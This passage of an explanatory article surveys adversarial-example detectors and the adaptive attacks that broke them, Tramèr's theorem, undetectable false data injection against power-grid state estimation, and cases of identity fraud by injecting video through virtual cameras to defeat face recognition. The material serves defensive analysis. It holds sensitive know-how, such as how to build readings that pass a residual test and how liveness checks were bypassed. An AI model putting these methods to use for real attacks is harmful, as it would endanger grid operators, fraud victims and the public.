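Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the developers had not released their code, and they found the one that reads inner layers difficult to train, so the originals may have worked somewhat better than the rebuilt versions. But a better-trained detector would still have to withstand an attack that takes its output into account, and none of the developers had shown that theirs could.

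### Defences that their developers had tested adaptively

Researchers took the criticism seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that developers tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen defences from the three leading machine-learning conferences. Most tried to classify altered images correctly, but some also rejected suspicious ones. They got past all thirteen, at least partly, although developers had already tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

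One of the defences, a detector built on the dilemma between fragile and extreme predictions, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the gap between the predicted class and the others shrinks. The gap shrinks a lot if the image lies close to the boundary between two classes, as after a Carlini–Wagner attack, or if the model was unusually confident at first, as after an ordinary gradient attack. The developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps.

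Tramèr and colleagues looked for images that were neither fragile nor extreme. For each photograph, they picked a clean image of another class, such as a cat, and altered the photograph until the model gave it the same scores for all classes as the clean image. This ensured that the model's confidence was ordinary. The detector caught 17% of these images. When they also made the scores match under random noise, the model misclassified every image and the detector caught none, which is below its false alarm rate on clean images.

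A small change can leave an image as far from the decision boundary as a typical clean image, and with the same confidence. This is strong evidence against the dilemma as a general argument. The result holds for ordinary models, but Tramèr and colleagues note that matching clean images in this way is hard on a model trained to resist adversarial examples, and that their attack would probably fail there.

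"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" argues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences it examined. Breaking each one took a person who read the code, formed a hypothesis and tried several attack objectives. If an adaptive attack fails in testing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the defence works, since the tester may have missed the right objective. An attacker also has to do some skilled work to get past a new kind of check.

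*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them with adaptive attacks. Adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on altered images with their correct labels, has withstood such attacks. But it lowers accuracy on clean images and takes a lot of computation for large models, and its protection does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

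### Tramèr's theorem

The long record of failed detectors does not rule out a better one, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. Tramèr proved that anyone with a robust detector can turn it into a robust classifier, which researchers have found very hard to build.

By "detector" he means the check and the model together. A detector is robust for a clean input $x$ at distance ε if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every other input within ε of $x$. A classifier cannot reject inputs, so it is robust at distance ε only if it correctly labels every input within ε of $x$.

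The theorem says that a detector that is robust at distance ε yields a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows on an input $\hat x$, which someone may have altered:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

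To prove the theorem, take any clean input $x$ for which the detector is robust at ε, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within ε of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search will find something, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search might find some other accepted input $x'$ first. But

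$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

so $x'$ also lies within ε of $x$, and a robust detector labels every input correctly that it accepts there. The classifier's answer is therefore correct in both cases.

For example, suppose two clean inputs lie on a number line, 0 in class A and 10 in class B. The check accepts only inputs within 1 of either, so the detector labels inputs from −1 to 1 as A, labels inputs from 9 to 11 as B, and rejects everything else. This detector is robust at ε = 8, because an attacker who starts at 0 can reach only −8 to 8, where every input is labelled A or rejected, and one who starts at 10 can reach only 2 to 18, where every input is labelled B or rejected.

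The classifier should then be robust at distance 4. If the attacker moves 0 to 4, the detector rejects 4, so the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The detector accepts only the inputs between 0 and 1 in that range and labels them all A, which is correct. If the attacker moves 10 to 6, the search runs from 2 to 10 and finds only B. The input 5 is more than 4 away from both clean inputs, so the theorem does not cover it. The search from 1 to 9 finds an A at one end and a B at the other.

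Now suppose the check mistakenly accepts 7 as well, with label B. The classifier may then go wrong at 4, because its search can find 7. But the detector is no longer robust at 8 either, since an attacker can move 0 to 7.

The theorem also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε, which rejects an input whenever some other input within ε/2 gets a different label. On our line, a classifier that labels inputs below 5 as A and those above 5 as B yields a detector that accepts only inputs below 1 or above 9. Being able to reject inputs therefore doubles the distance that a defender can cover, but it also causes a false alarm on every clean input for which the original classifier was not robust.

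### What published detectors had claimed

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published claims were plausible. For each detector, he subtracted the false alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the model's ordinary error rate from 100%. This gives a cautious estimate of the share of inputs on which the detector would be robust if the published figures held against every attack. He then compared this estimate with the share on which the best known classifier is robust at half the distance.

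For 12 of 14 detectors, the developers' claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed, though none of the developers had claimed a breakthrough in classification. The 75% claimed for one detector on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best one reached 30%. The published figures for feature squeezing on ImageNet implied robust accuracy of at least 67%, compared with 54% for the best classifier.

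This does not prove that the twelve claims were false. Many of the developers had reported only that their detector caught certain fixed attacks, and Tramèr read those figures as estimates for the worst possible attack, which some developers did not intend. But a defender who wants to rely on a detector against informed attackers needs the stronger claim to be true.

A detector can pass the test and still not work. The detector that compares scores under noise was one of the two whose claims were modest enough to pass, at 66% compared with 79% for the best classifier. But Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

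### Replies to the theorem

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use. For an image, step 2 requires searching all pictures within a certain distance, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently with a neural network. A defender can therefore reply that a slow classifier might well be much more robust than existing fast ones, so a good detector would imply nothing surprising.

Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether more computing time would make classifiers more robust, but he doubts it. Fast classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing time. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and the errors appear on new ones. Nobody has found a way to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust without more data.

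Tramèr also compared defences whose robustness is mathematically proven. The best such classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel could change by up to 4 of 255 brightness steps, and the best such detector on 37% at 8 steps. With the classifier at 8 steps and the detector at 16, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results are close to what the theorem predicts, although Tramèr adds that slow computation could plausibly help more with proofs than with ordinary robustness.

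A second reply is that the theorem covers only small changes. The proof adds two distances together, so it needs a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for adversarial stickers, the size of the altered patch, does not have this property. The theorem also does not apply to an invented invoice or to yesterday's readings sent again today, because neither is a slight alteration of a true input.

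The most important reply concerns checks that use extra information. Suppose a detector receives a temperature reading and a second reading from a thermometer the attacker cannot reach. The construction still turns this detector into a classifier, but that classifier also receives the second reading. It would not be surprising if such a classifier were robust, so comparing it with existing classifiers, which receive only the input, no longer gives a reason to doubt the detector.

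Past queries can also give a defender extra information. An attacker without a copy of the model has to send many similar inputs and learn from the answers, so a "stateful" detector compares each query with earlier ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that a known adaptive attack got past a new detector of this kind only by adding so much noise that the attack no longer served its purpose. The detector's developers argue that any other adaptive attack would need similar amounts of noise, but they tested this only for some attacks.

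### A guarantee that works for whole batches

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that a classifier that can reject inputs can withstand an attacker who knows everything and can alter inputs without limit. The classifier's extra information is the batch of incoming inputs, which it examines as a whole before deciding which ones to answer.

In this model, the defender first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. Then $n$ genuine inputs arrive, and the attacker, who has seen the training data and $h$, replaces any number of them with inputs of his choice. The defender then chooses which inputs to reject, without knowing which ones the attacker changed.

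Her algorithm looks for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on all training examples but disagrees with it on many of the incoming inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. In the line example, suppose the training examples are at 0 (class A) and 10 (class B), and $h$ places the dividing point at 5. If the attacker sends many inputs at 4, the algorithm finds that a dividing point at 3 fits the training data equally well but puts these inputs in class B. It therefore rejects everything between 3 and 5.

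This works because the true rule is one of the possible rivals, provided it belongs to the same type of classifier as $h$. If $h$ were wrong on many of the accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm is fairly unlikely to reject genuine inputs because they resemble the training examples, on which all rivals agree with $h$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the batch that the classifier accepts and gets wrong is at most $r$, and so is the share of the original genuine inputs that it would reject, where

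$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

The number $d$ measures how flexible the type of classifier is. It is 1 for a classifier that divides a line at a single point. With 10,000 training examples, 10,000 incoming inputs and δ = 1%, $r$ is about 5.4%.

Under this guarantee, the classifier may reject a share of the batch as large as $r$ plus the share that the attacker altered. If the attacker replaces 40% of the inputs, the classifier may reject about 45%. Most of those rejections are justified, but the same formula applies when nobody attacks and the data has simply changed. If honest users start sending inputs that look nothing like the training examples, the guarantee allows the classifier to reject all of them.

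Goldwasser and colleagues showed both cases with handwritten letters. They trained on eight lower-case letters, and an attacker then found one misread example of each and repeated it 3,000 times with a tiny change to a single pixel. On this batch, 77% of the answers SelectiveNet gave were wrong. This classifier decides on each input separately, so if it accepts a misread example once, it will accept all 3,000 copies. A simple version of the batch algorithm rejected most of the copies and made few errors. When half the batch consisted of unmanipulated capital letters, most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

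The guarantee also limits only the share of errors. In our example, a limit of 5.4% on 10,000 inputs allows about 540 wrong answers, and an attacker may need only one. Flexible models also need enormous amounts of data: for a $d$ of one million, the formula requires about 29 billion training examples, and as many incoming inputs, to bring $r$ down to 5%. If even the best classifier of the chosen type is wrong on 2% of inputs, nobody can guarantee that errors and false rejections will both stay below 5%.

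Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, report that the method performed badly with neural networks in a realistic setting against newer attacks designed for classifiers that learn from the incoming batch. They still think rejection and batch information are worth combining, and have proved that doing so can reduce the amount of training data a robust classifier needs.

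### Training a detector against adaptive attacks

Developers of new detectors now usually attack them as part of testing. Zhou and colleagues tested USAD with an attack that combines two goals in one objective, raising the classifier's error and lowering USAD's statistic. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks that target the classifier and detector together. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that link images with text, was tested against an attacker who knew its scoring method but not the clean images it would use for comparison.

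*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) goes further and uses adaptive attacks to train the detector. The method leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it as a "verifier". In each round, an attack program alters the training images so that the classifier assigns them to a wrong class and the verifier no longer recognises the correct one. The verifier then learns to recover the correct label from these images. In use, the system has to run the classifier first, because it rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier predicted.

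Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured the bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepts. The attacker knew both networks and could change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, the bypass rate was 53.8% with adaptive training and 99.8% without it. The full method let through an average of 57.2% over three training runs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also directly attacked four simpler detectors, which judge an input by the classifier's confidence or internal values. Each let through at least 98%.

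Adaptive training clearly helps, and the result is more credible because the figures are too modest to imply a breakthrough in classification. By Tramèr's method of counting, they amount to robustness for about 30% of images at 8 steps, while the best classifiers of 2022 already achieved 79% at 4 steps.

However, the protection depends on the kind of change the verifier was trained against. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried an attack that limits the overall change to the image instead of the change to each colour value. The bypass rate rose to 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on a set of photographed house numbers, but was only 37.6% on a third dataset.

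Even the 53.8% figure understates what a fully informed attacker can do, because he can test altered images on his own copy of the detector and submit only those that pass.

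## The case for checking inputs against independent measurements

Some engineers hold that a check is only as strong as the evidence the attacker cannot change. A test of whether an input looks natural uses only the input itself, so the attacker controls all the evidence, and he can practise on his own copy of the detector. If the power company instead rejects any weather feed that differs by more than one degree from its own thermometer, which the attacker cannot reach, he can move the temperature by little more than a degree, even if he knows the rule perfectly.

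This kind of guarantee requires a rule that unmanipulated data always satisfy and at least one reading that the attacker can't alter. Power grids can provide both because physical laws relate the readings of many meters. Researchers have worked out which false readings a grid operator's check will miss and how many meters the operator must protect to catch them.

### The residual test

State estimation is the calculation of a grid's condition from its meter readings. In the simplified linear version, known as the DC model, the unknowns are the voltage angles at the buses, the points where lines meet. The angle describes how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of the voltage at another. The power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. With $m$ meters and $n$ unknowns, the readings are

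$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ lists the readings, $x$ the unknowns and $e$ the meter errors. Each row of the matrix $H$ describes how one meter depends on the unknowns. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine the numbers in $H$.

There are normally more meters than unknowns, so no $x$ fits every reading exactly. The operator uses the least-squares estimate, which makes the weighted sum of squared discrepancies as small as possible:

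$$\hat x = (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}Wz$$

The matrix $W$ gives accurate meters more weight. The residual, $z - H\hat x$, is the part of the readings that no state of the grid can explain. The operator raises an alarm if the residual's length, $\lVert z-H\hat x\rVert$, exceeds a threshold τ. If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, the squared length, in units of the typical error, follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, so the operator can set τ to give the false alarm rate she accepts. Planning and control programs use $\hat x$, so the residual test is a plausibility check on their input.

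For example, suppose three identical lines join three buses in a triangle. Only differences between angles matter, so the operator sets the third angle to zero and looks for the other two, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In suitable units, the meters on the three lines show $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, so

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The true readings are 5, 3 and 2. If an attacker changes the first to 8, the best fit is $x_1=7$ and $x_2=4$, which would produce readings of 7, 4 and 3. Each reading differs from the fit by 1, so the residual has a length of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. With a typical meter error of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.98, so the operator gets an alarm.

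She cannot tell which meter is false, because all three are off by the same amount. In larger grids with more spare meters, a single false reading usually stands out. Engineers have long removed the reading with the largest residual relative to its expected error, then repeated the test until the remaining readings pass.

### False readings that agree with each other

Suppose the attacker also changes the third reading, so that the operator receives 8, 3 and 5. The values $x_1=8$ and $x_2=3$ fit these readings exactly, so the residual is zero even though the estimate of $x_1$ is wrong by 3.

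Power engineers already had methods for several bad readings that mask one another, and these looked as if they would stop attackers too. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that they would not, because all of them relied on the same residual test to decide whether anything was wrong. Let the attacker add the vector $a=Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any list of errors he wants in the estimate. Least squares then returns $\hat x+c$, and

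$$\lVert (z+Hc)-H(\hat x+c)\rVert=\lVert z-H\hat x\rVert$$

The residual does not change, so if the unaltered readings would have passed, the false ones pass too, whatever the threshold. In the triangle, $c=(3,0)$ gives $a=(3,0,3)$.

Conversely, if we ignore meter errors, any change that does not have the form $Hc$ leaves a residual, so we know exactly which manipulations the test misses. Nobody knows this for a test of whether a photograph looks natural.

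Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. In each grid, meters recorded the power entering or leaving every bus and the flow on every line. An attacker who could choose his meters needed only four in every grid, because some buses connect to the rest of the grid by a single line. Changing the angle at such a bus affects four readings: the power at that bus, the power at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line. In the 300-bus grid, the attacker needed at most 27 of the 1,122 meters to put a chosen error into one chosen unknown, and between 55 and 140 to do so for ten.

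An attacker who cannot choose which meters to control has a much harder task. When Liu and colleagues picked 30% of the meters at random, an undetectable attack existed in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only about 10% on the 118-bus grid. They also proved that an attack always exists if the attacker controls at least $m-n+1$ of the $m$ meters, because the remaining meters are then fewer than the $n$ unknowns and cannot determine the grid's state on their own. For the 300-bus grid, which has 299 unknowns, this threshold is 824 meters.

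### How many meters the operator has to secure

If the operator secures some of the meters, perhaps by authenticating their messages, an undetectable attack has to leave those meters' readings unchanged. If she secures only the third meter in the triangle, the attacker needs $c_1-c_2=0$, so he can still shift the estimates of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount. Readings of 7, 5 and 2 leave no residual, and both estimates are wrong by 2.

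If the defender secures the second and third meters, the attacker needs both $c_2=0$ and $c_1-c_2=0$, so $c_1$ must also be zero. He then can't make any undetectable change, even though he still controls the first meter.

The same reasoning works for any grid. Let $H_S$ contain the rows of $H$ that belong to secured meters. The attacker needs a nonzero $c$ with $H_Sc=0$, and none exists exactly when $H_S$ has $n$ independent rows. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) calls a set of $n$ independent readings "basic measurements" and shows that protecting such a set is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. The operator therefore needs as many independent secured measurements as there are unknowns, and two meters that record the same flow count as one.

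In the five test grids, this comes to between 24% and 30% of the meters. An operator who cannot afford to secure so many can protect the unknowns that matter most. In *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, Bi and Zhang (2013) look for the cheapest set of meters to secure, given that these meters must determine the chosen unknowns by themselves. To protect only $x_2$ in the triangle, for example, securing the second meter is enough.

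The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because an operator who has secured $n$ independent meters could calculate the whole state from those alone. The remaining meters improve accuracy, help to find faults, and hinder an attacker who controls only a few of them, but they do not protect against one who controls them all. The protection therefore comes from securing data, and the theorem shows how much the operator has to secure.

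Meter errors can also hide small manipulations. Suppose the second and third meters are secured and the attacker raises the first reading by 1. This shifts the residual by only 0.58, so the false reading passes about four times in five and raises the estimate of $x_1$ by 0.67. A limit on input error protects a model only if the model does not respond strongly to errors of that size. The small changes that Imgrund and colleagues made to weather observations were enough to move a hurricane in the forecast.

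### What the attacker has to know

Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows $H$. They conceded that this is a strong requirement, since power companies usually keep such information secret, but noted that commercial grid maps and satellite photographs reveal part of it. For a single attack, the attacker needs to know only the columns of $H$ that he uses. To raise $x_1$ in the triangle, he needs to know only that the first and third meters respond equally to it and that the second does not respond.

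Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, asked what an attacker must know to construct every undetectable attack when the meters record line flows. Their answer concerns closed loops of lines. If we multiply each flow in a loop by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and add the results with the correct signs, the total must be zero. In the triangle, this means the first reading minus the second minus the third must be zero. The readings 8, 3 and 2 give 3, which breaks the rule, while 8, 3 and 5 satisfy it.

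Li and colleagues proved that the residual test on a linear grid checks only these loop rules. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines and therefore 69 independent loops. The attacker has to know the loops and the relative reactances of the lines in them, but not the overall scale of the reactances or anything about lines that belong to no loop. If the operator meters only line flows, no other meter can check the reading of a line outside every loop, so an attacker can falsify that reading without touching another meter.

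Secrecy doesn't completely protect the loop rules either, because an attacker can infer them from genuine readings, which follow them. In simulations on the 118-bus grid, Li and colleagues reconstructed the rules from past flow readings alone. Their reconstruction overlapped with the true rules by more than 99% when the noise was below about 6% of the typical flow, and by about 91% at 10%. They needed past readings from every line, so they suggest that operators withhold or aggregate some of these data. Operators can also alter the network from time to time so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date, but this helps only if it changes the loop rules.

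Bi and Zhang (2014) proposed a related defence that keeps exact reactances secret instead of securing meters. According to Li and colleagues' argument, it can work only while the attacker cannot infer the relative values from old readings.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found the same limit even with the nonlinear equations that real grids follow. A residual test measures how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible set. If false readings are physically possible, that distance is no larger than for honest ones. Xiao and Weng trained a neural network on simulated past readings from six test grids with up to 200 buses. They built the general form of the power-flow equations into the network but gave it no line parameters.

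Li and colleagues set the detection threshold so that about 95% of honest readings would pass. Their false readings passed 95.1% of the time, and a learned detector that also works with residuals let through 96.9%. Tripling the size of the changes lowered these figures only to 92.4% and 94.6%. The attack was less successful when the attacker had less past data or controlled fewer meters, and on the 14-bus grid its success dropped sharply below a certain number of meters. Li and colleagues consider finding every undetectable attack on a nonlinear grid without knowing its layout an open problem, but an attacker does not need to find them all.

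An attacker who learns the rules from noisy data will get them slightly wrong, and a defender who knows them exactly can use those errors to detect the attack. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector with loop rules taken from the real layout separated attacked from normal readings better than detectors based on data alone. This advantage holds only against poorly informed attackers, because an attacker who knows the true $H$ can build readings of the form $a=Hc$, which obey every loop rule.

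### Checks in front of learned grid models

Some researchers estimate a power system's state with neural networks, which are fast and can work with fewer meters. They check the readings first because bad ones can ruin the network's output. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which between 10% and 50% of the inputs to such a network were outliers. The network's errors grew considerably, but they stayed low when a statistical check found and corrected the outliers beforehand.

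Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System*, used a similar check on real data from an American utility. The check compares each reading with the range expected from the training data and replaces outliers with the training average. The whole step takes less than 33 milliseconds, fast enough for meters that report 30 times a second. It substantially reduced voltage errors at the five buses for which they show results.

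Moshtagh and colleagues list cyberattacks among the causes of bad readings, but they did not test a coordinated attack. Their check examines each reading separately, not whether the readings agree. False readings that each stayed within their usual range would pass, even if they contradicted one another. In this respect the check is closer to a range test than to a residual test. The operators also do not yet see which readings the software has replaced, though Moshtagh and colleagues plan to add warnings.

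A residual test could not fill the gap in this grid. Special meters called phasor measurement units directly monitor only 133 of its 1,493 buses. The larger of the two networks estimates 2,986 values from 746 readings, using patterns in simulated operating conditions that Moshtagh and colleagues generated from past data. Those patterns can make the estimate accurate on an ordinary day, but they are not measurements of the grid's current state. Because there are fewer readings than unknowns, the operator cannot meet the condition of Bobba and colleagues for the whole grid, even if she secures every one of these meters.

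A different design builds resistance to bad data into the learned estimator. In *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025), accuracy fell only slightly when the share of outliers doubled from 15% to 30%. A second test zeroed all readings at 15% of the buses, as a failed device might. Such zeros usually conflict with the readings at neighbouring buses, whereas a coordinated attacker would avoid such conflicts.

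### Counting evidence outside the grid

In other fields too, a defender can list the quantities she needs to know and count the independent readings of them that the attacker cannot change. An invoice with a net amount, a tax and a total has three numbers but only one unknown, so a mismatch among them can expose a typing error. But a forger who fills in all three calculates the tax and the total from a false net amount, just as the attacker in the triangle calculates the third reading. The buyer's own purchase order is better evidence, provided the forger cannot edit it.

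Readings also have to be independent in the sense that someone who can change one cannot change the others in the same way. Two weather websites that republish the same forecast are one source, and two meters that report through the same computer are one source to an attacker who controls that computer. The matrix $H$ does not show who can change a reading, because its rows describe only how readings depend on the state of the grid, so the defender has to trace how each reading reaches her.

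The exact laws that relate power flows mostly do not carry over to temperature readings. Thermometers that nobody has tampered with may differ by three degrees when they are a few kilometres apart, so a check that compares them has to tolerate a difference of that size. Chen and colleagues' attacker needed about three degrees to distort a demand forecast. More stations can narrow the tolerance, but no equation determines the temperature at one place from the temperature at another as tightly as the loop rule determines the flow on a power line.

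No equation can check a photograph of a dented car against an independent measurement. An insurer can compare it with a picture taken by its own inspector, but it needs a person or a trained model to determine whether they show the same damage. If the insurer uses a model, an attacker who cannot alter the inspector's picture can still search for a photograph that the model wrongly accepts as a match.

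## The case for securing the system instead of judging the input

A photograph of somebody else's dented car can look exactly like one from an honest customer. Some security engineers conclude that checking whether an input looks right is often pointless. They would rather establish who sent it and whether it is new, and limit the harm a wrong answer can do. For example, whatever the photograph looks like, an insurer might accept claims only from customers who have registered in person, and pay no more than €500 until an inspector has seen the car.

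### Three manipulations that looked normal

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert released a video of a red handcart full of phones rolling through Berlin while Google Maps showed a traffic jam around it. According to an interview in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), each of the 99 phones had its own Google account and SIM card. Others have repeated the stunt with as few as 20 phones. Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks* reports that the false jam diverted real cars to other streets.

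The phones reported their true speeds and positions, which were possible, agreed with each other and resembled those from a real traffic jam. Range tests, consistency rules and comparisons with past data would probably have accepted them. So would signature checks and tests for old data, because real phones were sending their current positions. Google's software went wrong by treating slow phones as slow cars. People can produce the same data without manipulating anything. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where a crowd on foot produced a jam on the map with no cars nearby.

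Ninety-nine phones in one cart count as a single source, as do two websites that republish the same forecast. A traffic camera would have provided independent evidence. Google could also try to recognise how a phone is travelling. Android Authority (2020) reported that Google joked it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but had no formula for wagons yet.

One version of Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them to the control room in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges (Ralph Langner, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, 2013). The plant did not use machine learning to monitor the centrifuges, but a model given the same values would have been just as wrong as the operators.

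Every replayed value was in range. The worm had recorded the values together, so they also agreed with each other and would have passed a residual test. A comparison with past data would have caught the replay only if it looked for exact repetition, since real sensor noise does not repeat every 21 seconds. An attacker who records a whole day makes the repetition harder to notice. A separate pressure gauge that the worm could not reach would have exposed the attack.

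In the third case, attackers in China fooled the face recognition of a government tax system. *ATLAS* (2020), MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps. The attackers bought personal data and high-resolution face photos on an online black market and registered tax accounts in the victims' names. They used software to turn the photos into videos of the faces blinking. They then played these videos on modified phones through a virtual camera, an app that passes any video to other apps as if it came from the phone's own camera.

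The face recognition system accepted the videos, and the attackers used the accounts to send invoices to supposed clients. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that two people ran the scheme through a shell company starting in 2018 and collected $77 million.

The names matched the faces because the attackers had bought them together. The fraud would also have passed a comparison with the photograph on each victim's official record and a test for blinking. A detector for artificial video might have caught it if the animation was poor. Otherwise, the tax office would have needed evidence about the camera or a meeting with the person.

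### Signatures and freshness

A digital signature lets a receiver check where data came from without judging whether it is plausible. Suppose a thermometer contains a secret key $k$. For each reading it calculates

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_k(\text{device},\ \text{value},\ \text{time},\ \text{counter})$$

and sends σ along with the reading. The receiver uses a matching public key to verify that σ fits. If an attacker changes 21 °C to 24 °C on the way, the signature no longer fits, and he cannot calculate a new one without $k$.

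The time and the counter protect against replay. If the signature covered only the device and the value, yesterday's message would still be valid today. With the counter, the receiver can reject any message whose number is not higher than the last one. An attacker could still hold back a new message and deliver it an hour later, so the receiver also rejects readings that are more than, say, a minute old. Alternatively, the receiver can send the thermometer a new random number to include in its signed answer, so that an attacker cannot use an answer recorded earlier.

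Signature checks do not get weaker when the attacker knows how they work. An attacker can adjust an input step by step to lower a learned detector's score, but a nearly correct signature fails just as a random one does. If he can only alter messages in transit, the largest change he can make without detection, ε, is therefore zero.

A digital signature protects a reading only after it leaves the device that holds the signing key. Stuxnet ran on the controllers between the sensors and the control room. If those controllers had signed the readings, the worm could have made them sign recorded readings with the current time. To prevent this, the sensors themselves would have had to sign the readings.

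Even then, a signature proves only which device the data came from, and the data can still be misleading. Someone can hold a lighter under a thermometer that signs its readings, or point a camera that signs its footage at a screen. The secured power meters of the previous section have the same limit, because someone can tamper with the wiring they measure.

Authentication still makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to go to the device. Drawing on their examination of deployed machine-learning products with millions of users, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that putting an object in front of a camera is far more work for attackers than replacing the pixels directly. Projecting a false road sign, for instance, takes the right equipment in the right place. Such attacks remain possible, but an attacker who wants to alter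 many images may have to visit every camera instead of changing them all remotely.

### Liveness tests and injected video

Many face recognition systems first run a liveness test, which checks whether a living person is in front of the camera. Some tests require the person to turn their head or read out a number, while passive ones only analyse the picture. Both kinds are meant to detect presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a photograph, a screen or a mask.

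The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 passive programs from 45 developers on nine kinds of presentation attack in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023). Some developers' programs caught two or three kinds, but none caught them all. If a program missed 1% of printed photographs and 60% of masks, an attacker who knew this would wear a mask, whatever the program's average error rate.

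The Chinese attackers instead used an injection attack, in which the false video never passes through a lens. Such attacks still work against some current products. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes how staff at the biometrics company iProov combined widely available face-swap tools with virtual camera software, got past the liveness checks in a test environment and completed the identity verification. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains that the attacker replaces the live feed in software.

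iProov has a commercial interest in the problem, and one successful test doesn't show how often such attacks work. But the result makes sense, because a test designed to recognise paper, screens and masks may find none of their traces in a video that was never in front of a camera. Asking the person to turn their head may not help either, since a live face swap can follow the attacker's own movements.

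*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) examines the camera instead of the face. It reports that a model trained on data about how cameras behave in authentic sessions can identify injected video. This gives the defender evidence of injection that remains even if the face swap improves. However, the attacker may control the device that supplies the data, and can try to make a virtual camera behave like a real one.

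A camera that signs its pictures with a key in protected hardware would complement a liveness test. The signature forces the attacker to put something in front of the lens, and the liveness test then examines what is there. Neither is enough alone, because the camera would also sign a video played on a screen, and a video injected in place of the camera feed may pass the liveness test.

A liveness check and a signed camera together would not have stopped a fraud in California that MITRE also lists. A man obtained fake driver's licences with stolen names and photographs of himself in wigs, then applied for unemployment benefits. The identity service ID.me compared his selfie with the photograph on the licence and found a match. The selfie showed a living person, and a signed camera could have taken it. The check failed because the man had supplied both pictures. Comparing his selfie with a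 photograph from the authority that had issued the real person's licence could have exposed him.

### Authenticated data pipelines

Web connections make authentication difficult in practice. Encryption protects a bank statement on its way to the customer, but the bank usually doesn't sign it, so the customer can't prove to anyone else that it is genuine. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) proposes "protected pipelines", or props, to solve this without changes to the bank's website.

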